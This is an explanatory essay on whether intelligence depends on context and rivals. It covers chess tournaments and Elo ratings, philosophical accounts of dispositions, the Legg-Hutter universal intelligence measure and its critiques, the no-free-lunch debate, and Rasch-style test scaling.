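# Is intelligence relative to its context? What gains in capability are worth when rivals also improve

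## What does it mean to say that intelligence depends on context?

Intelligence, in the broad sense that researchers apply to people, animals and machines, is an agent's ability to reach its goals in many kinds of situations. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a crow or a chess program. Psychologists estimate intelligence from test scores, computer scientists from performance on sets of problems, and biologists from what animals do when food is hard to reach. Each method places the agent in a particular setting, which raises the question of whether intelligence belongs to the agent alone, as mass does, or exists only relative to the setting and the other agents in it.

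How much an improvement in intelligence is worth depends on whether intelligence is valuable only relative to that of rivals. If it is, a gain that everyone shares, such as better schooling or faster computers, leaves each party in about the same position. If intelligence is also valuable in itself, people could use the same gain to cure diseases and solve open problems in mathematics, even though nobody has pulled ahead. Economists, biologists and game theorists have all worked on versions of this problem, often without using the word "intelligence".

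A computer chess tournament gives the case for the comparative view in its simplest form. Each team enters a fixed program that uses as much computing power as its owners supply. One team adds 10 MIPS a year (MIPS are millions of instructions per second, an old unit of computing speed). A rival team adds 20. The first team's machine gets faster every year and plays better chess, but the team wins no more games than before, because the machine across the board has improved by more. So, the argument goes, intelligence is contextual: extra intelligence is worth something only against opponents who have not gained as much. (Whether the slower team really gains nothing depends on where the two teams started and on how much playing strength an extra MIPS buys. Suppose for now that it gains nothing.)

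The natural reply accepts the tournament example but rejects the conclusion. When every contestant in a pool is improving, the typical difference between two chosen at random stays the same as the general level rises. But an improving program still gains on anything outside the pool that doesn't change, such as last year's version of itself or an endgame position that every machine in the pool had failed to solve, whatever the other teams do.

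People who give this reply usually add that the outside comparisons are the ones that matter. This added claim is less secure, because it fits a mathematician facing a conjecture but fits an army facing another army rather badly.

### Resources, capability and outcomes

The tournament mixes three quantities that can change independently. Resources are what an agent uses to perform, such as computing power, money, time or brain tissue. Capability is how well the agent performs given tasks with given resources. The ability to shape outcomes (often called "power") is how far the agent can bring about the results it aims for in a particular world, which includes other agents.

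The slower team's resources rise by 10 MIPS a year. Its playing strength rises too, and anyone can check this by giving the machine the same hundred test positions every January and counting how many it solves. That count is an absolute measure, since the standard stays the same when other agents change. The share of tournament games won is a relative measure, which depends on who else entered. The team can solve more positions every year for ten years while its share of wins stays flat or falls, because its rivals are improving too.

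Resources, capability and wins can also change in other combinations. If the strongest rival withdraws, the team wins more games with the same machine and program. If a programmer finds a better way to search through moves, capability rises on the same hardware. If the game were noughts and crosses, which a cheap computer already plays perfectly, extra MIPS would add to resources without improving capability.

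The programmer's case suggests a stricter use of the word "intelligence", which some people prefer. Anyone with money can buy a faster machine, but getting more out of the machine one already has takes an innovation. On this view, intelligence is whatever connects resources to performance, rather than either one. One way to measure it is to divide performance by resources, but this ratio drops sharply when someone receives far more money than they can usefully spend, even though they are no less intelligent than before. A defender of the ratio can answer that only the resources *needed* should count, because someone who could solve a problem for five dollars before inheriting a fortune can still solve it for five dollars afterward.

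That answer works for problems with a fixed goal, but it is much less useful for contests. The computing power a program needs to win a game of chess depends on its opponent, and it goes up if the opponent gets a faster machine. A better alternative to the ratio is a returns curve, which shows how much capability each further unit of resources adds. A flattening curve doesn't imply that an agent has become less intelligent, and two agents with equal resources can have quite different curves. But even a complete returns curve describes only resources and capability, not how much of the world the agent gets to arrange as it likes.

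A thought experiment illustrates the last gap. It involves a copy of the Earth whose people have fifteen slots of working memory (the small mental store that holds what a person is currently thinking about), live to 140 and stay in education until they are 45. One of them arrives here at fifty, looking twenty-five. She might end up running the planet, or she might drift into radical politics, spend a night in a cell after a rally turns violent, appear briefly in the newspapers and never be heard of again. Her capability is the same in both stories, and it is hard to tell which to expect from her memory span and schooling alone.

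### Relative to what?

"Intelligence is relative" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

It can mean that intelligence is relative to the tasks chosen. On this view, there is no fact about whether a chess champion is more intelligent than a novelist, because any overall ranking depends on how much weight somebody gives to skill at chess and skill at fiction. Evidence against this view would be that people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so that almost any reasonable mixture of tasks puts people in roughly the same order. For human beings there is a good deal of such evidence. The essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, the American college admission test, where 1 would mean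 that each score fixes the other exactly. Squaring 0.72 shows that one score accounts for about half the variation in the other. That is far too much for every skill to be independent, but it still allows for many people who write beautifully and cannot do algebra.

The same essay mentions Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who scored 135 on an IQ test. The score can seem surprisingly low for perhaps the best player alive, or surprisingly high for a man known for chess, since it puts him in about the top one per cent on a test of general ability. Both reactions seem fair, because a strong but imperfect correlation between chess skill and general ability should produce roughly this result.

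Whether breadth comes at the expense of depth is an empirical question, and the SAT figure does not support the idea that people who are good at one thing tend to be worse at others. People sometimes assume this trade-off anyway. In the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman believes he is a top-tier chess player on the strength of one opening, though most of the town would name Mr. Neumann as its champion. Humman reasons that Neumann is an all-rounder and therefore, as a matter of logic, a master of nothing. The SAT figure cannot show how far the correlation between abilities extends beyond humans, who have similar brains and much the same schooling. A chess engine can beat every living player but cannot write a postcard, so the claim that intelligence is relative to the task is easier to defend for machines.

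The tournament argument relies on a different claim, that intelligence is relative to the rivals present. An agent's standing changes when its opponents change, even if the agent and its tasks stay the same. This can be tested by putting two agents with incompatible goals into the same world many times and seeing whose goal comes about. The agent that reliably gets its way is the stronger. A hopeful hypothesis is that each agent can be given a single score, and that a large enough difference in scores will predict the winner for any pair. The hypothesis would fail if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Such contests are called non-transitive, and predators that eat one another in a ring would be an example. No single score could describe these results, because an agent's strength would depend on which rival it faced.

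If the hypothesis holds, on the other hand, strength is less relative than the tournament made it look, though results remain as relative as ever. The Elo rating, which chess players have used for decades and which carries the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, shows how both can be true. It gives each player a number, estimated from past games, and predicts results from the difference between two numbers:

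expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and the score counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of zero, the power of ten equals 1 and the expected score is 0.5. With a gap of 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the expected score is 1 divided by 1.316, or about 0.76. So a player rated 200 points above the opponent should take about 76% of the available points.

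Only the gap appears in the formula. Suppose two evenly matched teams each gain 200 points of real playing strength. The gap is still zero, the expected score is still one half, and the league table gives no hint that anything has happened. Now let one of the two play a program that nobody has touched in the meantime, and that used to be its equal. The expected score has gone from 50% to 76%. The tournament argument describes the first of these matches and the reply describes the second, and one formula covers them both without strain. (It does so by assuming that a single number per player is enough, so it cannot serve as evidence that rings of the A-beats-B-beats-C kind are rare.)

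Finally, someone who calls intelligence relative may be thinking of a changing environment. The environment is everything an agent acts on and receives information from. It may contain other agents, but this version of the claim does not require rivals. For example, one flood can move the sandbanks in a river and make much of a pilot's knowledge of them useless. Chess engines offer a more controlled example. Stockfish, one of the strongest, evaluates positions with a neural network trained on positions from ordinary chess. If it starts without its queen and a rook, it has to evaluate positions unlike those it was trained on. It might still play very well, but its record in ordinary chess doesn't establish that, and a human opponent who has prepared for the handicap may have an advantage beyond the extra material.

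It would count against this last claim if the same agent or agents still ranked highest after the rules changed and all had the same time to adjust. If that happened repeatedly, it would be reasonable to say that the agents carry something with them from one setting to the next. Doing well after a single change would be weaker evidence, since the new setting might happen to resemble the old one.

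### Mass, weight and the key to a door

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions lists "ability", "capability" and "power" among the many words writers have used for them, and notes that some philosophers also analyse mental states in dispositional terms. If intelligence is a disposition to reach goals, we can ask whether it depends only on the thing that has it, as philosophers ask of dispositions generally.

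In *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), Jennifer McKitrick addresses the general question by comparing perfect duplicates. A disposition is extrinsic if an object can have it while a perfect duplicate of that object lacks it, and intrinsic otherwise. Mass is usually considered intrinsic, because an exact copy of a brass block would have the same mass as the original even if the copy were on the Moon. The copy would weigh less there, because the Moon would pull on it with about a sixth of the force that the Earth exerts on the original. A key's power to open a particular front door is extrinsic, like weight. If someone changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, even though the key itself is unchanged.

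Not everyone accepts that description. Seungbae Park, in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017), lists Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis (in *Finkish Dispositions*, 1997) among those who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. He also attacks the definition that McKitrick's case relies on. She requires four things of a disposition: a manifestation, circumstances for it, a true statement about what the object would do in them, and an expression in ordinary language that openly refers to the disposition. Park requires only a true statement that the object would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition. He argues that his definition is simpler and, unlike hers, consistent.

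Someone on the intrinsic side can say that the key can still open locks of a certain shape, as it always could, and that the door just no longer has such a lock. For the question about intelligence, the choice between these descriptions matters less than one might expect. Both sides agree that the key used to get you into the house and now does not. They disagree about whether the description of the key's power should specify the lock ("opens locks of this shape") or only the door ("opens this door"). The same choice arises with opponents. A chess program can lose the power to beat the world champion overnight, when the title changes hands, but it keeps the power to beat Kasparov as he played in 1985 for as long as nobody alters the program.

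Lewis also points out, crediting the philosopher C. B. Martin, that dispositions can come in pairs. Two things are each disposed to respond to the other, and they produce the response jointly when they meet. Winning a game of chess looks like a case of this, since it takes one player disposed to set a trap and another disposed to fall into it. Lewis then turns to pairs in which one partner is "finkish", his word for a disposition that comes or goes precisely when something puts it to the test. A competent rival can be finkish. She would fall into your trap today, but if you announce the match, she spends a month studying your games, and the weakness is gone by the time you play. So you would not win, even though she has the weakness now and you know how to exploit it. An ordinary lock does not change when someone prepares to pick it, which is one reason why a fixed obstacle (a problem or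 opponent that does not adapt to the agent facing it) is a poor guide to a contest with someone who does adapt.

Whether intelligence is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what the word means, as the duplicate test shows when applied to a chess program. Imagine that an exact copy of the program and its machine enters a weaker tournament in another city. Given the same position and the same amount of time, the two machines play equally well, so capability is intrinsic, like mass. But the copy wins its tournament while the original finishes ninth, so the ability to shape outcomes is extrinsic, like weight. The tournament argument draws a conclusion about intelligence from a fact about winning, and that conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means success against the competition rather than capability.

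Capability has two complications, though. The first is where to draw the boundary of the agent. If the program counts as the agent and the machine as a resource, two identical programs will perform differently on different machines, so they are equally capable only when compared with the same resources. The same is true of a scholar with a library and her duplicate without one. The second complication is harder to resolve. Capability is performance at given tasks, so someone has to choose the tasks. The same chess program is superb at endgames and useless at crosswords, and the duplicate test can't determine which tasks to use because it only checks whether the copy does as well as the original.

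## Can intelligence be measured without choosing an environment?

One way to avoid choosing the tasks is to use all of them. If the score covers every possible environment, it doesn't depend on whether the examiner selects tasks such as chess endgames or crosswords.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, set out to build such a score, one that would work for a person, a monkey or a learning program. They collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and kept what most of them had in common: an agent, surroundings that it does not fully know in advance, and success at some goal. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this definition into a formula.

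### Adding up every environment

In their model, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent always aims for as much reward as possible. This sounds like one narrow goal, but the environment fixes what earns the reward, so the goal can stand for winning at chess, getting out of a maze or translating a letter. The rewards in any one environment add up to 1 at most. The score is

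Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over any chance events. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 3-bit program counts for 1/8 and one with a 5-bit program for 1/32. The score is the sum (Σ) of weight times reward over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within the limit.

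Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and they defend this with a familiar kind of test question. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 write 10. But the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents for the same preference.

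Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), uses a game to explain why the score should average over many environments. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps each note he says yes to, and the questioner takes the rest. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner, as he had planned from the start, shoots anyone who does. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, and it does better across many such games.

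The formula ranks some agents in an order most people would accept. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a fairly small weight, and the machine is useless in the rest. A crude learner scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions brought reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random, which is enough to exploit some regularity in most simple environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with weights of this kind. No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate K in general, so people can only approximate the score.

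Even AIXI, the top scorer, is not the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge about Earth, while a purpose-built driving system starts with a good deal. The driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

Legg and Hutter describe their measure as "absolute", "unbiased" and "objective". No rival appears in the formula unless an environment happens to contain one, so the measure is absolute in the sense that an agent keeps its score when other agents improve. Whether it is also unbiased depends on where the weights come from.

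### Changing the machine

The weights come from program lengths, which depend on the programming language. A task that takes one line in a language designed for it may take fifty in another. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a general-purpose computer on which to measure all the programs. Theorists use an idealised one called a universal Turing machine, but there are many of these, and the formula does not specify which to use.

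Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8. On one machine the maze has a 3-bit program and the card game a 5-bit program, and on another machine the lengths are reversed.

| | Maze | Card game | Score if the maze counts 1/8 and the card game 1/32 | Score if the maze counts 1/32 and the card game 1/8 |
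|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.113 |

A comes first on one machine and B on the other, although A and B haven't changed. A small difference between the machines is enough to reverse the ranking. A leads by 0.5 in the maze and B by 0.6 in the card game, so A comes first only if the maze weighs more than 1.2 times as much as the card game. A maze program one bit shorter than the card game's meets that condition, but if the two programs are equally long, B comes first.

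The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with the help of a translating program. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator, which is the same whatever the program does. A 100-bit translator adds little to a million-bit program. But the weights are powers of two with program length in the exponent, so those 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

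Legg and Hutter list several weaknesses of their measure, including that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as only simple reference machines are compared.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined how bad the effect could get. They first explain that the invariance theorem does protect compression and prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts by considering every computable explanation of the data and giving shorter ones more weight. When it predicts a fixed sequence of bits generated by some program, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. A badly chosen machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

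An agent that has to act may never recover from a bad choice of starting weights. Leike and Hutter show this for any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". They give a very large weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing and gives zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. An AIXI that starts with these weights will do nothing, provided that the reward it expects from doing nothing is above some tiny amount. Experience cannot correct this, because while the agent does nothing, that environment looks exactly like the harmless ones. The agent can find out which kind it is in only by breaking the rule, which risks losing all future reward.

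Measured on an ordinary machine, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. Changing the measure instead of the agent has a similar effect. If almost all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever, AIXI scores almost 0, while an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. For any computable rule of behaviour, even "do nothing", some choice of weights makes it nearly the most intelligent agent possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

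Nobody would use such a machine in good faith, but excluding it on principle requires a definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find such a definition have failed. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine would still require somebody to choose the standard. Short translators are also less of a safeguard than they seem. If the rigged machine keeps AIXI obedient whenever obeying promises a reward above 1/1000, Leike and Hutter estimate that programs for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on the rigged one.

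The result proves that mathematics alone does not determine the weights, but the machines people would actually choose might still give similar comparisons of, say, Deep Blue and a human being. Legg and Hutter expected simple machines to give similar results, and they may have been right, but no theorem proves it.

### Is there a free lunch in an orderly world?

François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network library Keras, raised a more radical objection. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

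Suppose someone flips a coin three times, and you see the first two results and guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. If you see two heads, the sequence is either HHH or HHT, and either guess is right for one of them. The same holds after each of the other three openings. So every rule gets four of the eight sequences right, whether it follows the trend, bets against it or always says heads. Even after a thousand heads, one possible sequence continues with a head and one with a tail. If all sequences count equally, past flips don't help you predict the next one.

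Chollet inferred that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem. On his view an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human. (He also argued that an agent's surroundings limit what its intelligence can do, which is a separate claim.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here, because real-world problems are not drawn evenly from all logically possible ones. For example, when a coin has come up heads a million times in a row, the next flip is more likely to be heads than tails. He argues that in such an orderly world some methods are more general than others, and he illustrates this with four methods, each more general than the last.

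On the bottom rung is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Above it comes Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives the next flip

probability of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 73 heads in 100 flips it gives 74/102, or about 0.725, nearly matching the fixed guess of 0.73 on the one coin that guess suits. After 7 heads in 100 flips it gives 8/102, or about 0.078, while the fixed guess is still 0.73. A human ranks next, because someone who sees HTTHTTHTT soon knows what comes next, whereas Laplace's rule only settles near one third for heads. Solomonoff induction ranks highest, because it can learn any pattern that a short enough program generates, but like AIXI, it is impossible to run on a real computer.

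The ladder refutes Chollet's inference. The theorem applies only if every sequence counts equally, and without that assumption it is sensible to call Laplace's rule more general than the fixed guess. But Chollet is right that no method is general until somebody specifies how much each problem counts. Yudkowsky uses the world we live in to specify this. He describes human intelligence as corresponding to a class of problems that is "potentially very, very broad", so he too defines it relative to a class of problems. On this reading, the two disagree about how wide an environment can be before the word "specific" stops being useful. I think Yudkowsky has the stronger case, since people coped on the Moon without having evolved there.

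The ladder's order seems obvious because each method does nearly as well as the one below it on the problems that suit the lower method, and much better elsewhere. Agents A and B in the maze and the card game are not related in this way, so the ladder also leaves cases like theirs unranked. All four methods on the ladder only make predictions. The choice of machine has a bounded effect on Solomonoff induction, for the reason Leike and Hutter give, and their bad cases arise when a predictor has to act on its predictions.

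### Letting the environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that no single environment, however well designed, can replace the infinite list, at least if the environment contains no element of chance. For any agent in such an environment, a second agent could ignore everything it observes, repeat the first agent's actions from a prewritten script, and collect exactly the same reward. If reward in that environment were the measure of intelligence, the two agents would be equally intelligent, however clever the first one was.

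Chance spoils the trick, because one list cannot suit every deal of the cards. This is how Legg and Hutter's score escapes Alexander's proof. Their weighted sum is mathematically the same as performance in one enormous random environment, which begins by drawing an ordinary environment according to its weight. (Memorising still goes a long way. Leike and Hutter show that a large enough table of AIXI's early responses can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, if later rewards count for less and less.)

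Alexander compares the intelligence of two agents instead of assigning each a number. He treats environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earned more reward in it. The margin doesn't matter, just as an Elo rating ignores how decisively a game was won. He argues that the size of a margin means little because for every environment there is another that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

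A simple majority vote among environments can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C in the maze, B, C, A in the card game, and C, A, B in a third environment. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, covers the general case. It applies when there are finitely many voters and at least three candidates. If a voting method always yields a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two candidates only by how voters rank those two, then it copies the preferences of one voter.

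Having infinitely many voters makes it possible to avoid this problem, and Alexander does so with an ultrafilter, which specifies which groups of environments count as winning. However the environments are split into two groups, exactly one of them wins. A winning group still wins if it gains members, and the environments shared by two winning groups also form a winning group. The last condition prevents circular rankings. If A beats B throughout one winning group and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C wherever the groups overlap. Since the overlap is also a winning group, A ranks above C.

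Ultrafilters make comparisons between agents consistent, but they have two drawbacks. Mathematicians can prove that there are ultrafilters in which no single environment determines the result, but it is impossible to write one down, so nobody can carry out the comparison. There are also many such ultrafilters, and they can give different results. If A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, the choice of ultrafilter determines who is more intelligent. Alexander acknowledges the hidden choices. He compares an agent with a cautious copy that stops playing once it has earned a total reward of 1. He argues that if environments can punish as well as reward, which of the two is more intelligent should depend on how averse to risk we are.

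### Adding other agents to the test

Someone willing to choose the weights may still object to basing them on simplicity. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, argue that an environment picked by simplicity will almost never contain another agent. They suggest that testing intelligence this way might be like designing the test for Mars. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes, but the children did better on social problems. They add that a very simple program can beat the smartest human on many simple tasks, so a score dominated by such tasks will overrate simple programs.

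An early trial gave some support to these worries. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe a prototype test in which the subject moves around a small network of cells. Two figures called Good and Evil walk through it in a fixed pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards. In preliminary results, humans usually scored about the same as fairly simple learning algorithms. This may be because the test lacked other agents or because it gave too little credit for building on earlier knowledge. The results do not show which mattered more.

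Putting opponents into the test makes it circular. Hernández-Orallo (2013) remarks in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that a game's difficulty depends on the rules but most of all on the opponents. To know how hard the test is, then, one must already know how intelligent the opponents are. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that picking opponents at random would allow comparisons between two agents but would not produce a universal scale.

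The 2011 proposal tries to build the opponents up from nothing. It starts with randomly drawn agents, most of them very simple, in a randomly drawn environment. At each step an agent may die, with a probability that depends on its average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1:

probability of dying = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the best possible average dies with probability 0.01 and one with the worst possible average with probability 0.51. New agents replace the dead. From time to time a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, so survivors must be good at dealing with each other rather than with one particular environment. After many steps the population should contain more capable agents, and intelligence is then the ability to do well among them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the resulting set of weights the Darwin–Wallace distribution,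 after the two discoverers of natural selection.

This explicitly includes other agents in the measure, but it requires more choices than Legg and Hutter's formula. Someone must set the number of agents, the number of steps, the death rate and the rate at which environments change, as well as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that this produces infinitely many definitions of intelligence. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) later defines social intelligence with separate weights for the environments, the line-ups of other agents and the tested agent's position among them. Once all of these are fixed, an agent's score no longer changes when agents outside the test improve, though it still depends on which agents are in the test.

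### One scale, several or none

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think the search for the right weights is hopeless. They accept something close to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, but they reject measuring it with a single number. If somebody lists all the types of task, weights them, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 on Model X, they argue, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

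Leike and Hutter support half of this by proving that other weights can give a very different result, but the weights in their proof are not at all plausible. The claim that equally *plausible* models will give different results is a judgement, and how convincing it is depends on the agents. Human abilities tend to go together, as the SAT scores show, so many reasonable weightings will rank people similarly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are mainly concerned with AI systems, which they expect to be far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others. The weights matter a great deal for such a system. For the same reason, they argue, a high IQ test score is weak evidence of what else a language model can do, and a silly mistake does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

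They also question whether humans are as general as we like to think. We would fail at almost all our plans in interstellar space, in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust, and we cannot detect electric fields in water. This list and Yudkowsky's example of the Moon are both accurate. The Moon example shows how far human methods reach beyond the conditions in which they evolved, while the list shows how small that range is compared with everything there is.

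Some agents can still be ranked without a single scale. Suppose an agent C scores 0.95 in the maze and 0.5 in the card game. C beats A (0.9 and 0.2) in both, so C ranks above A under any positive weights. C beats B (0.4 and 0.8) only in the maze, so their ranking depends on the weights. Without chosen weights, the agents form a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others have none.

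The number of pairs of agents this comparison can rank depends on the list of environments. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list contains all computable environments, no agent ever does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For every agent that might lose such a comparison, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes the other. Ranking agents this way therefore requires leaving some environments out. With a shorter list, many comparisons are easy, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure.

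Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that can be used to compare humans with AI systems. He judges six candidates, including IQ scores, reward maximisation and learning efficiency, by standards taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that definitions of vague everyday concepts are more or less satisfactory, rather than right or wrong, and that they should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Chen finds prediction the most promising candidate and extends it to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

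The second half of that definition makes the measure depend on the environment again. An accurate forecast of rain may save a farmer's harvest but be useless to a prisoner in a cell. Even to measure accuracy alone, somebody has to decide which parts of the future count. Carnap's standards can still help with that decision, because a choice may be arbitrary, in that logic does not force it, and still be more useful to scientists than the alternatives.

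In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) give the most thorough rejection of a context-free measure. They argue that intelligence belongs to agents-in-contexts rather than to agents alone, where the context may include surroundings, tools, language and other agents. They compare this to an electric circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The whole circuit is disposed to light a bulb screwed into the socket, but no single part or pair of parts has that disposition, because the bulb stays dark if any part is missing. Similarly, they say, the larger system performs the task, and an agent's performance generally does not carry over to a different context. They conclude that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that one agent's intelligence is not comparable with another's.

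The circuit analogy fits success, which requires both an agent and a suitable world, but it is less helpful for the claim that agents are not comparable. Barack and Jaegle agree that a battery has its own disposition to drive a current through whatever wire connects to it, and an electrician can compare two batteries by putting each into the same circuit. Similarly, one can compare two chess programs by having each play the same opponent with the same clock. Barack and Jaegle's argument is stronger for agents that have adapted to different ways of life, because it is hard to think of one environment that would suit both an octopus and a person.

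## What does a score won against other players measure?

We can compare two chess programs that have never played each other by having both play the same third program. Competitive ratings extend this idea to a whole pool, in which every player's results help to measure the others. This method needs no list of environments or weights, but the players it measures against may improve.

### Ratings without a zero point

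Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players' ratings, not from the level of either one. If a chess federation added 500 points to everyone's rating overnight, a match between players rated 1700 and 1500 would become a match between players rated 2200 and 2000. The gap would still be 200, so the stronger player would still expect about 76% of the points, and both lists would fit any set of results equally well. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) sets the level by convention, requiring the ratings in a pool to add up to zero. The average is then zero every year, however much everyone has improved.

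Updating ratings game by game hides general improvement in the same way. After each game a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

where K is a constant, often 16 or 32. If K is 16 and the players have equal ratings, the winner gains 8 points and the loser drops 8. Both may have studied all winter and be playing far better chess than a year ago, but the total stays the same.

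The average in a real pool drifts because players come and go. A child who enters at 1200 and rises to 2000 takes 800 points from other players, whose ratings fall even if they play as well as before. Someone who enters at 1500 and retires at 1300 leaves 200 points with the other players. So a rising average doesn't show that people are playing better. It may be due to inflation, which in chess means that a given rating indicates weaker play than it used to.

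Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, explains that differences between ratings on this kind of scale are meaningful because they determine the chances of winning, but ratios are not, because the zero is arbitrary. A player rated 1600 is not "twice as strong" as one rated 800, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

### Test questions as opponents

Educational testing has a close relative of the Elo formula, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

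probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If we replace the question's difficulty with an opponent's strength, this becomes the Elo formula in different units, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. Questions can therefore be rated like opponents, with harder questions rated higher. For example, someone rated 1700 should solve a chess puzzle rated 1500 about 76% of the time.

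But a chess puzzle doesn't get harder as players improve. If every pupil in a class gets better at chess, they will solve the puzzle more often, even if none of them overtakes another.

A frozen program anchors a rating list in the same way. Suppose programs A, B and F all start at 1500, and A and B then each gain 200 points of playing strength while nobody changes F. If we hold F's rating at 1500, the other two rise to 1700. One fixed opponent is enough to set the level of the whole scale until the others become much stronger. Once A is 800 points ahead, F scores only about 1% against it, and further gains barely change that result. Somebody then has to add a stronger frozen opponent, and any error in its rating carries over into later ratings.

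School surveys use the same idea on a large scale. PIRLS's *Scaling Achievement Data* describes an international reading survey in which each child answers only some of the questions. The organisers use item response theory, a family of models that includes Rasch's, to describe pupils' achievement and measure trends between rounds of the survey. Such comparisons are possible because the rounds overlap, usually by sharing some questions.

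If Rasch's model fits, it also removes part of the worry about who chooses the tasks. Suppose Ann gets a question right half the time and Ben a quarter of the time. Her odds are 1 to 1 and his are 1 to 3, so hers are three times as good. The model requires the same ratio on every other question. If Ben gets an easier one right three times in four, Ann should get it right nine times in ten. The difficulty cancels out, so any selection of questions should give the same ratio.

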